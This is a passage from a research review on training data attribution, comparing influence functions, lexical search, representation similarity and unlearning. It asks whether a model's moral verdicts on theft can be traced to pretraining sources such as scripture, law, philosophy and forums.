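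| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Worse |

Guessing would give 50% on the grammar tests and almost nothing on the facts. Removing the text lowered accuracy on three of the four grammatical patterns to roughly the level of guessing. The models still handled "there" well, perhaps because the filter missed some examples of a pattern that is easy to learn. Because of such cases, Sindlinger and colleagues tested the influence scores only on items that the full model got right and the model trained without the text got wrong.

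Even the low figures are far above chance. If 100 of the 5 million scored sentences mention both halves of a fact, a random draw of ten would include one of them about once in 5,000 tries. But a researcher who reads only the ten highest-scoring sentences for a fact should expect about seven to lack the property she is looking for.

Lexical search did perfectly on reflexive pronouns because that property is the presence of particular words, which is what the search looks for. It did badly on facts because it contrasted a correct sentence with an incorrect one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search favoured any sentence that mentioned France. It improved substantially when it used the correct sentence alone.

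Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee," for example, contains no reflexive pronoun, but "his" agrees with "boy," and such agreement is part of what the model has to learn. For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten K-FAC sentences named only one of the two relevant entities, for example Paris but not France, and only 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to dividing each gradient by its magnitude, which gives a single name a great deal of weight in a very short text.

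The test counts a sentence that names only Paris as a miss. The method may have picked it by mistake, but the sentence could also be a real cause, since a model that has read about Paris very often may answer "Paris" to any question about a capital.

The second step of the facts test also has a weakness. The full Wikipedia model recalled about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, and the filtered model, trained without the relevant text, lost 261 of them. The net loss was only about 100 facts, so the filtered model must have gained roughly 160 that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. Without text about Warsaw, for instance, the model can rank "Prague" first as the capital of the Czech Republic. But each model was trained only once, with its data in a different order, so chance may have caused some of the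 gains. If so, it probably caused some of the 261 losses too, and no method could have traced those to the removed text.

### Removing the text that scores highly

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether text without the property can still cause the behaviour. They trained five small language models (67 million parameters), differing only in their random initial parameters, on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they scored every sentence with EK-FAC, using a contrastive query that compared correct and incorrect sentences. They then set aside all the direct evidence (sentences their filters identified as containing the phenomenon) and removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

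Each retrained model had the same initial parameters and saw the remaining sentences in the same order as before. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also retrained without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with words of similar frequency. On test sentences that they had not used to compute the scores, removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The additional drop in accuracy, averaged over the models, ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12.

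The damage was also largely confined to the targeted phenomenon. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by a median of 0.3. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 did less damage, even though they shared more words with the test sentences. This helps explain the earlier result for reflexive pronouns. Lexical search is very good at finding sentences that contain "himself", but among sentences without direct evidence, those that share words with the query don't matter most.

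Most of the influential text was indirect evidence. Direct evidence made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and never more than 34.1%, even before Dai and colleagues set it aside. For a rule about pronouns and distant subjects, one indirect sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive pronoun but lacks the relative clause that makes the rule difficult. So Sindlinger and colleagues' figures probably understate how often influence functions find real causes.

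The losses were largest, though, for phenomena that the models had barely learned, where a small change can shift many answers. The filters may also have let some direct evidence through, and Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand. More importantly, they showed that a large group of high-scoring sentences matters more than a random group, but not that the size of a score predicts the size of the loss.

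A similar test on toxic language was much less successful. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and scored the training examples by their average influence on a set of toxic completions. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of it reduced toxicity by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

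Simpler filters did better on a model of the same size. Coalson and colleagues measured toxicity as the score of the most toxic of 25 completions per prompt, averaged over prompts. It fell from 0.557 to 0.413 when they removed documents containing banned words, and to 0.339 when they used a toxicity classifier. The comparison isn't exact, because they replaced the filtered documents with clean text. Still, a word list would have been better than whole-document influence scores for finding the text that makes this model toxic.

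The contrast with the grammar study may be due to differences in the query and the length of the texts. Dai and colleagues compared correct sentences with incorrect ones and scored single sentences. Coalson and colleagues' first attempt used only toxic completions and gave each document one score. Its high-scoring documents often contained common words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity.

The improved method, IF-Guide, subtracts the influence on harmless completions and scores each token separately. It favours documents with many high-scoring tokens, because taking the highest-scoring tokens from the whole corpus did not work. It marks about 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones. During training, the model is penalised for assigning these tokens a high probability. Toxicity fell by 82%, from 0.557 to 0.101.

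Scoring tokens was only one of these changes, so the result can't be attributed to it alone. The penalty matters most for the question of causes, because it trains the model against a toxic phrase, whereas a model that never sees the phrase just doesn't learn from it. The 82% figure therefore shows that the marked tokens are useful for suppressing toxicity, not that the original model learned 82% of its toxicity from them.

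### Scoring a whole scripture or court opinion

The toxicity result calls for caution in a study of source types, because scripture and court opinions are long and mostly about subjects other than the moral question being traced. Exodus forbids stealing in four words of the King James translation, but much of the book describes the flight from Egypt and the construction of the tabernacle. In *Regina v Dudley and Stephens*, the remark that extreme hunger doesn't justify theft is a small part of an opinion about killing at sea.

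A document's influence is the sum of its tokens' influences. Suppose the judge's remark about hunger has an influence of +5 on "wrong", and the rest of the opinion adds up to −4.5 through thousands of tiny effects, so the whole opinion scores +0.5. A forum reply consisting only of "stealing is stealing" might score +2 and rank above it, although the opinion contains the strongest condemnation. Conversely, a long document without any judgment of theft could accumulate a high score from its style.

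It would therefore be better to divide every document into passages of similar length, say 200 tokens, which would also reduce the bias towards fragments. Keeping the token scores within each passage lets the researcher see whether a high score comes from the condemnation of theft or from archaic verbs. However, the score for "steal" in "Thou shalt not steal" describes the effect of learning to predict that word after the previous three, so it depends on them too. This makes the passage a better unit than the word for comparing scripture with law.

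### Why a score may not predict the effect of retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, studied why influence functions predict retraining well for simple statistical models and often poorly for neural networks. They separated the discrepancy into five parts and measured each on several kinds of network, including language models:

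- **Starting point.** Retraining begins from random parameters, while the influence function describes a change to the finished model. A neural network can have many equally good solutions, and a fresh run may end at a different one.
- **Damping.** The constant added to the curvature acts like a penalty for moving far from the finished parameters. Retraining has no such penalty.
- **Unfinished training.** If the original training stopped early, continuing it without one document also improves the fit to all the others. This changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing document.
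- **Linearisation.** The formula extends a straight line from the effect of a tiny change to the effect of a full removal.
- **Numerical error.** The computation with the inverse curvature is approximate.

The first three parts accounted for most of the discrepancy, and for most networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore conclude that influence functions are accurate for a different question, the one about adjusting the finished model, which Grosse and colleagues later adopted for large language models.

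This defence supports using the scores to find documents on which the finished model's verdict still depends. It helps less in the medicine case, because the hypothesis about source types is about how the model came to have its verdicts. A model trained without scripture might have learned from criminal codes to condemn theft. Its verdict would be the same, even though scripture has a high score in the model that was trained on it.

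Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, are more pessimistic. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b on small datasets and tested three ways of computing influence, two of which use curvature. One dataset contained 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, because Llama2-7b complied with about 90% of harmful requests after training on the full dataset and fewer than 1% after training on only the harmless examples. But when given a harmful answer, the influence methods ranked a harmful example first in at most 7.3% of cases for Llama2-7b and 21.2% for Mistral-7b. For an answer with instructions on insider trading, for example, one method ranked advice about recycling paper first.

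Comparing the models' internal representations worked far better. This method takes the list of numbers in the network's final layer at the end of each text and finds training examples with similar lists. It ranked a harmful example first in 97.7% and 96.0% of cases. The influence methods did well only when the task was easy, such as when half of the examples were harmful or the classes were different types of arithmetic problem.

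Li and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. The damping may be so large compared with the curvature that dividing by the curvature has almost no effect, which would explain why methods with and without curvature gave similar results. Gradients may also be unreliable when fine-tuning may not have converged. Finally, they argue that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Training on harmful and harmless data moved Llama2-7b's parameters by the same distance (0.13), but only the harmful data changed its behaviour.

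The last argument is weak, because two changes can have the same size but different directions, and the influence formula accounts for direction. The argument about damping is stronger for the methods that Li and colleagues tested, but it may not extend to pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues also compared methods with and without curvature, and K-FAC beat gradient similarity on all four grammatical patterns.

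Most of the tests in which representations succeeded count a result as correct if the training example belongs to the same class as the answer, which favours a method that looks for similar text. However, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and the representation method did best there too, on two of three datasets. Similarity would be misleading in the medicine case because the plea resembles a forum post. A comparison of representations would return forum posts even if the model had learned its leniency from philosophy.

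### Path-following methods and repeated runs

Path-following methods avoid some of these objections but have errors of their own. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* by leaving one example out of a single training step, repeating all the later steps and comparing the actual change with the predicted one.

Much of the error came from several methods' assumption that each training step simply follows the gradient. Most modern models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that also uses the gradients from earlier steps and rescales the step for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows AdamW's actual steps. For GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate (which controls the size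 of each training step). For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

Most of the remaining error came from linearisation, and this error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. The estimates can be good for a short fine-tuning run with small steps. Pretraining is much longer and usually takes larger steps, so the method would probably be least reliable for documents used early in training, including any that gave the model its basic concept of theft. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of each example's error without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so a researcher could use it to discard the least reliable scores.

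Random variation between training runs is a further problem. Two models trained on the same data can differ because they started with different parameters or saw the data in a different order. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the effect of removing one example is very sensitive to this randomness, so even exact retraining doesn't give a single correct answer. They had the resources for only one run per corpus size.

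Averaging over several runs can reveal the effect of removing a large group of documents, but not a single document. Suppose the log-odds of "wrong" in the exam question vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. If removing all scripture shifts them by 0.75, five runs with scripture and five without would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.32, which is enough to suggest a real effect. If removing one chapter shifts them by 0.001, reducing the standard error to the size of the effect would take about 500,000 runs of each kind. Using the same initial parameters and data order for both kinds of run, as Dai and colleagues did, should reduce the noise, but surely not enough for single chapters.

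Dai and colleagues' results are encouraging because the influential sentences mattered in all five of their models. Olmo 3 has only one published pretraining run of each size. A researcher could compare scores from several late checkpoints of a run, but these share the same initial parameters and most of the same training, so agreement between them would be weak evidence of what another run would have learned.

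### Whether the methods agree with each other

A researcher might try to avoid retraining by computing scores with several methods and trusting the documents on which they agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Four used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models, and three counted shared words.

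They compared the methods' full rankings of the training data and the document representations behind those rankings. They also tested, on random pairs of documents, whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Within each of the four families, the representations were very similar and the rankings agreed moderately. Between families, agreement was low and depended on the task, but varied little between models.

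So gradient methods and word-matching methods mostly measure different things, and Schoenegger and Roth suggest that a complete account of influence may need several kinds of method. But comparing their rankings can't settle which method is right, and even agreement doesn't prove that the documents caused the behaviour. In the individual examples Schoenegger and Roth looked at, agreement between families of methods came partly from shared words and quirks of the prompts. In the medicine case, BM25 and TrackStar might both rank exam-style documents highly because the prompt is phrased like an exam, which would not independently confirm that the model learned its verdict from them.

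Implementation choices can also affect the rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of applying K-FAC and EK-FAC on a small set of queries. Two gave nearly the same rankings, with correlations of at least 0.90. The third saves computation by processing many queries together in a simplified form, and its rankings correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75. It was only slightly worse at placing relevant sentences in the top ten, so methods can rank most of the corpus very differently and still be about equally good at putting relevant sentences at the top. A study of source types depends on the whole ranking because it adds up scores over many documents.

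### Applying the tests to moral verdicts

The experiments didn't include moral verdicts, so applying the results to them is inference. The main difficulty is that Sindlinger and colleagues' test requires a property that occurs in particular sentences and that a filter can identify. They chose their grammatical patterns for this reason. A program can find nearly every "himself" in a corpus, but it can't find everything that might teach a model that theft is wrong, which could include a fable about a greedy fox, a report of a burglary trial, and an insurance form with a question about whether the owner has informed the police.

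If most of the influential text for a rule of grammar is indirect, an even larger share probably is for a moral judgment. In the facts test, many top sentences named Paris but not France. Similarly, many top documents for the medicine case might mention theft but not need, or medicine but not theft. Some would be real causes and others noise, and the researcher could not tell which were which by reading them.

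Source types are easier to isolate than moral content, because a researcher can identify many of them by where the documents appeared. She could remove translations of scripture without deciding what each verse teaches. But the model's verdict on theft might well stay the same, since sermons, laws and novels also condemn it. She would then learn from the experiment that the verdict doesn't require scripture, but not whether high influence scores for scripture were correct.

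The evidence supports comparing groups of documents more than reading lists of the top ones. In most of Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, sentences with the property being tested had a higher average influence than the others, even where few of them reached the top ten. The exceptions were gradient similarity and K-FAC on reflexive pronouns, and gradient similarity on words that need a negation. This suggests that an average over thousands of legal passages may be informative even when the score of a single court opinion isn't, provided the researcher has an independent check on the method.

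Model size is another obstacle. The pretraining experiments on grammar and toxicity used models small enough to retrain repeatedly. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for validation, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours even though each had only 67 million parameters. Models this small can assign a higher probability to "himself" than to "herself", but they are unlikely to give stable verdicts about a parent who steals medicine.

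A partial test is possible on a larger model. The researcher could take a late pretraining checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and continue training on 100 billion tokens of the same mix without scripture. By the rule of thumb used for the gradient calculations, this takes about 2,900 GPU-hours:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10²¹ operations

Four such runs, each without one source type, and a fifth without a random group of passages would take about 14,600 GPU-hours. The random passages should match the removed text in length and word frequency as closely as possible, because removing scripture also removes a lot of archaic English. The researcher would then compare the actual shifts in the log-odds of "wrong" with those the influence scores predicted. If the scores ranked the four types correctly, that would mildly support the method, since a random ranking would be correct one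 time in 24. However, the model would already have read scripture earlier in pretraining, so a small shift would not show that scripture had been unimportant.

She could also plant a verdict whose source she knows. Sindlinger and colleagues mention an earlier study that inserted invented words into training text to see how models learn grammar. For a moral version, she could invent an act that no real text discusses, such as "velling", which might mean ringing a neighbour's bell after dark. She would then add scripture-style passages that condemn velling and forum threads that excuse it to the training text. If the trained model condemned velling in an exam question and excused it in a plea, she would know which passages had taught it each verdict, and could check whether those passages received high influence scores.

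A method that failed this test would be hard to trust on the medicine case. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the model could learn about velling only from a few hundred planted passages, whereas almost every kind of writing contains judgments about theft.

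## What has been found when opinions, culture and reasoning are traced to pretraining text?

Researchers have traced several behaviours related to moral judgment, including social reasoning, political opinions and assumptions about other cultures, to real training corpora. The closest precedent for the medicine case is *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, in which Matlin and colleagues estimated how documents in Dolma 3 influenced the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

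### A map of social and technical reasoning

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes social reasoning as the ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions, intentions and everyday moral choices. Matlin and colleagues measured it with SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations. They compared it with ARC-Challenge, which tests scientific reasoning, and with two parts of the general test MMLU, which cover knowledge of the social sciences and of science and engineering (STEM). The four tests pair each subject, social or scientific, with both reasoning and knowledge, so the researchers could see how much each difference changed which pretraining text was influential.

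They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of WebOrganizer's 576 combinations of topic and format, 5.68 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar. For each test, they averaged the scores within each combination and standardised the averages. A score of +2 means a combination's average is two standard deviations above the mean for that test. They computed the documents' gradients with the pretrained model and the questions' gradients with the post-trained one, which follows multiple-choice instructions more reliably.

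| Test | Formats with the highest average scores | Score of Literature × Customer Support |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Customer Support (1.07), Documentation (0.44), FAQ (0.35) | +16.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | Documentation (1.97), Academic Writing (0.66), Truncated (0.56) | −1.92 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Documentation (2.40), Academic Writing (1.10), Legal Notices (1.08) | −7.31 |
| MMLU STEM | Documentation (2.29), Legal Notices (1.24), Academic Writing (0.57) | −5.75 |

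Documentation and academic writing supported technical reasoning and both kinds of knowledge. Social reasoning drew on a wider mixture. Of the twenty combinations that scored highest for SocialIQA, ten were conversational or personal writing and ten were formal text such as manuals and structured data. Social Life × Q&A Forum, the combination closest to advice forums, ranked ninth. Words for mental states appear about three times as often in its documents as in the whole sample.

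Across all 576 combinations, SocialIQA's scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with scores on the other tests, which correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.86. The project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), gives 0.76 as the lower end of that second range. But the paper also reports that the other tests' correlations with one another average 0.52 more than their correlations with SocialIQA, which is possible if the lower end is 0.53 but not if it is 0.76.

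One combination, Literature × Customer Support, has a large effect on these results. It consists largely of short questions and answers for book clubs. Because the scores are standardised, their squares add up to 576 for each test, and this combination contributes 16² = 256 of SocialIQA's total, or 44%. Calculated from the published figures, SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests would rise to roughly 0.35 without it. SocialIQA would still be the outlier, but a less extreme one.

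Matlin and colleagues also conclude that the social and technical tests differ more for reasoning than for knowledge. The largest difference between topics is 0.91 for the two reasoning tests (Literature) and 0.63 for the two knowledge tests (Software Development). But each topic's score is an average over 24 formats, so the book-club text accounts for most of the difference in Literature:

(16.00 + 1.92) / 24 ≈ 0.75

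The next largest difference for the reasoning tests is 0.67, for Travel, barely above 0.63. The evidence that social reasoning has unusual sources is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this second conclusion.

### Tests with moral content

Matlin and colleagues ran the same analysis on several moral tests, and the model did poorly on some of them. It answered 53.3% of MMLU's questions on morality and the humanities correctly, where guessing would give 25%. On ETHICS, a large set of moral judgments where guessing would give 50%, it scored 42.6% on the questions about justice and 56.6% on the rest. MoralExceptQA, which is about when people may break a rule, is the test most like the medicine case. The model scored 63.5% on it, but the test has only 148 questions.

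For the MMLU questions, the book-club text again had the highest score, followed by industrial documentation. For ETHICS without the justice questions, industrial documentation came first. Crime & Law × Documentation ranked eighth for MMLU and sixth for ETHICS, and neither top twenty included any text about Religion or Social Life. But Crime & Law × Documentation had almost the same average score on the social and moral tests (2.41) as on the two STEM tests (2.34), so it apparently helps with multiple-choice tests in general. The rankings therefore don't show that Olmo 3 learned its moral judgments from legal text rather than from scripture or advice forums.

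These results are also a poor guide to verdicts because each query measured the probability of the correct answer, and the researchers averaged over all the questions in a test. Suppose "wrong" is the correct answer to half of the questions. A sermon that makes the model more likely to answer "wrong" to everything would help with that half and hurt with the rest, so its average influence could be close to zero even if it strongly affected the model's verdicts. The settings also appear to cut documents off after 1,024 tokens. If so, a long court opinion's score would reflect its opening and not the judge's reasoning.

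### Unlearning the influential documents

To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used *unlearning*, further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each of the 24 topics, they made the pretrained model unlearn the 200 documents with the most influence on a given test, then repeated this with 200 random documents from the same topic. Three runs per topic gave them 72 pairs to compare for each test.

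Accuracy on SocialIQA started at 80.3%, and unlearning the influential documents lowered it by a median of 1.60 percentage points more than unlearning random ones did (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2). The extra loss was 0.20 points for MMLU STEM and 0.17 for MMLU Social Sciences, and both confidence intervals included zero. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents lowered accuracy by 0.26 points less than unlearning random ones did. The influence scores therefore identified documents that matter for social reasoning, but did not reliably do so for the other tests.

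These comparisons took place within topics, so they test whether the scores correctly rank documents about literature against each other, but not whether literature matters more to social reasoning than software does. In a second experiment, which came closer to testing the map itself, the researchers made the model unlearn 2,000 documents from one topic at a time and, as a control, 2,000 random documents from the whole corpus. Unlearning the random documents hurt performance roughly as much as unlearning documents from a single topic, and on ARC-Challenge it hurt more than unlearning most topics did.

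A further experiment, using a test of understanding other people's minds called ToMBench, found a large effect that the influence scores had not predicted. Unlearning text about Social Life lowered accuracy on questions about hints, social blunders and similar matters by 24.4 points more than a control did (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 38.0). Unlearning text about science and technology had almost no effect. Yet Social Life had only a middling influence score for this test, and across the 24 topics there was almost no correlation between a topic's influence and the accuracy lost by unlearning it. Understanding a social blunder is arguably closer to moral judgment than anything in ARC-Challenge is, so the scores' failure to predict this effect matters for the medicine case. If advice forums had a low total influence on a verdict, a researcher could not conclude that they were unimportant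 without removing them.

The team is repeating the analysis on two other open models, but so far all the results come from Olmo 3.

### Counting political opinions

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) counted opinions in the training data instead of computing influence. They chose the corpora of Olmo 3, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B because the three do not overlap, and took random samples from them. Two language models then labelled each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

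Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The highest ratios were in Olmo 3's post-training data. In the pretraining and midtraining data, the ratio was 1.66 to 2.55, and only about 5% of documents had any political leaning.

Because so few documents are political, small labelling errors can distort the ratio. On a test set of news articles, the labelling method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may have undercounted left-leaning text in the corpora. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. That error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since the method labelled only about 5% of them as political. But even a 1% error rate would mean that nearly a fifth of the pages labelled political were neutral.

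Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. If S documents in a corpus support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus has the stance

(S − O) / (S + O)

If 300 documents favoured expanding welfare and 100 opposed it, the stance in the data would be 0.5. To measure a model's stance, researchers used 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They put each statement to the model in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to each version. The correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models was 0.88.

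This correlation is strong, but it is based on only eight issues. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.98, and even that assumes the issues are independent. They probably aren't, because people who want more social welfare often also want more environmental protection. The correlation could still be high if a model had learned a generally left-leaning outlook from a small part of its data and applied it to all eight issues.

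Ceron and colleagues also found very similar stances in the different pretraining datasets. Olmo 3's opinions would therefore probably correlate well with the contents of The Pile, Pythia's training corpus, which wasn't in Olmo 3's training mix. If so, a correlation between Olmo 3's opinions and its own training data cannot show that the data caused those opinions.

Researchers could rule out these alternatives by removing the documents that support expanded welfare, retraining the model and checking whether its stance changed on welfare but not on migration. Rosser and Lee tried something similar with Olmo's fine-tuning data in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They filtered out examples that showed a behaviour, such as a liberal lean, and trained the model again. Most of the behaviours hardly changed. This result is consistent with the correlation, which Ceron and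 colleagues found in most models even before post-training, so the lean may come from pretraining. It also shows that text can display a behaviour without being necessary for the model to have that behaviour.

The same counting method could produce a table of how often scripture, law, forums and philosophy condemn or excuse theft. But a corpus has only one stance on each issue, so its stance can't explain why a model gives different verdicts on the same theft. The measure of the model's opinions has a similar problem because it averages over 72 versions. A stance near zero means the model sometimes agrees and sometimes disagrees, but the average hides whether the wording determines its answer.

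### Asserting a claim and describing a scene

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) did intervene on the training data, and they studied a moral subject. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in each pair share a topic but differ in one of ten features. For instance, in a pair about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, one passage says there is "a moral duty" to free such animals, and the other says there is "a protocol".

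For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 matching passages without it, and repeated this with five random seeds. They used pretrained versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B so that post-training could not affect the results. They tested the models on 50 questions, each with a pro-welfare answer and an opposing answer that used nearly the same vocabulary. A model's preference is the average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the opposing one. The table shows how much higher the preference was after training on passages with the feature. Asterisks mark effects with p < 0.05.

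| Feature of the passages | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192* | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174* | +0.073* |
| Emotion words | +0.171* | +0.043 |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164* | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162* | +0.029* |
| Severe harm | +0.103* | +0.110* |
| Present rather than distant past | +0.069* | +0.069* |
| First person | +0.003 | Not significant |
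| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064* | −0.072* |
| Hedging | −0.142* | −0.095* |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that models pick up positions from text that asserts them, but learn only the scene from text that describes one. The results for moral vocabulary fit this conclusion best. Llama's preference was 0.774 before fine-tuning. It rose to 0.891 after training on passages with moral vocabulary and fell to about 0.72 after training on the neutral versions. The effect on Mistral was less than half as large, and its p-value of 0.049 is weak evidence because the researchers tested ten features.

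The largest effect on Llama fits the conclusion less well. In the example of the certainty pairs, one passage reports that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" a trapped animal and the other that preliminary data suggest one. Neither makes a moral claim. The certain passages also didn't raise Llama's preference above its starting value, and the uncertain ones just lowered it more.

If these effects also occur in pretraining, a sermon that calls theft a sin might shift a model's verdict more, per token, than a statute that lists the penalties or a philosophy paper that hedges its claims. This is a guess, because pretraining uses billions of documents rather than 100 short passages. The null result for first-person text is relevant to forum posts, which are usually in the first person, but Brazilek and Dunn tested whether such text changes a model's overall position, not whether it teaches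 the model to treat first-person questions differently.

Brazilek and Dunn first tried MAGIC and TrackStar on the matched passages, but the results were unstable because the difference between two such similar gradients was mostly noise. This is discouraging for the medicine case, where comparing passages that differ only in the claim they make would be the obvious way to separate a forum post's moral content from its style. A researcher would probably have to average the scores of many pairs, or fine-tune on the two sets as Brazilek and Dunn did.

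### Specific documents or general patterns

A model can reproduce an association from documents that state it, or generalise from documents that don't. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, tried to distinguish these cases. They gave OLMo-7B, an earlier Olmo model, prompts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures. They did the same for clothing, then used another model to extract the foods and garments from the completions.

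Li and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised the link between Japan and the kimono by searching the pretraining corpus for documents that mention both. They counted a document as evidence if it mentioned Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined and the two words appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other. If it mentioned Japan less often than that, but at least half as often as the others combined, the two words had to be within two sentences of each other. They divided the number of these documents by the number that mention kimonos to get Japan's share, and did the same for every other culture the model had linked with kimonos. They classed the link as memorised if Japan's share was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

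By this test, 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments were memorised. The rest fell into three groups. Some items, like the T-shirt, appeared for more than half the cultures without belonging to any of them. Others were memorised for one culture and carried over to another, as when the model put a Korean neighbour in a kimono. The third group consisted of vaguer versions of memorised items, such as "robe" for "kimono". Cultures that the corpus mentions more often had more memorised items.

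For some items, no value can reach the rule's threshold of 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Among n values, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the average, so the limit for an item linked with seven cultures is √6 ≈ 2.45. The problem affects items linked with six or seven cultures, because Li and colleagues use a different rule for those linked with five or fewer. More importantly, the test counts words that occur together, so, like OLMoTrace, it does not measure influence.

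The test would not work for verdicts. With only four source types, the limit would be √3 ≈ 1.73. Every kind of writing also uses the word "wrong", which makes it more like the T-shirt than the kimono.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to study a similar distinction in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each factual question had a mostly different set of influential documents, which often contained the answer. For the mathematical problems, a document that influenced one problem tended to have a similar influence on others of the same kind. The most influential documents for these problems usually did not contain the answers, but often demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code. The researchers searched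 only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, so they may have missed documents that contained the answers.

A moral verdict could resemble either case. The medicine case is very close to the Heinz dilemma, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made famous and many textbooks discuss, so the model may have learned a standard answer from them. The brother who took insulin from a clinic is less familiar, so a model would have to judge him using more general patterns, such as how people weigh property against need.

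A researcher could find out which possibility holds by using the comparison Ruis and colleagues made. She would write twenty new cases in which someone steals to meet an urgent need, and compute the influence of the same set of documents on each verdict. If the medicine case had its own influential documents, its verdict would resemble an answer to a factual question. If the same documents ranked highly for all the cases, the verdict would resemble an answer to a mathematical problem. She would also need to vary the form of the prompts so that a shared form did not determine the ranking.

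The answer affects how verdicts could be mapped to sources. Textbook discussions of the Heinz dilemma would be easy to label by source type. A general pattern might come from every source type at once, and the same documents might support both verdicts, as the legal document does in the two-parameter example.

### What remains for opposing verdicts

The table compares the five designs.

| Study | Target | Data unit | Method | Causal check |
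|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matlin and colleagues | Social and technical reasoning and knowledge; moral tests | Combinations of topic and format | TrackStar | Unlearning, but not for the moral tests |
| Ceron and colleagues | Stances on eight policy issues | Documents for or against a policy | Counts and correlation | None |
| Li and colleagues | Food and clothing of 110 cultures | Documents that mention both culture and item | Words occurring together | None |
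| Brazilek and Dunn | Preference for pro-welfare answers | Sets of 100 matched passages | Fine-tuning | Built into the design |
| Ruis and colleagues | Factual questions and mathematical problems | Single documents | Influence functions | None on the pretraining data |

None of the five studies traces two opposing verdicts on the same act. Matlin and colleagues come closest in model, corpus and method, but their queries measure correct answers, not the difference between "wrong" and "permissible". Brazilek and Dunn measure a preference between two moral positions, but they trace it to passages they wrote themselves. No published study appears to have used a contrastive moral query on a pretraining corpus labelled by source type, then removed one type to see whether the verdict changes.

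To fill this gap, a researcher would have to label the documents again and compute new scores. Re-sorting the existing scores would not work, because Matlin and colleagues plan to release averages for the 576 combinations but not the scores of single documents, and neither scripture nor academic philosophy has its own combination. The original project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, although that includes labelling more than a billion documents, scoring six tests and running all the unlearning experiments.

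## How does training after pretraining change the verdicts and the search for their sources?

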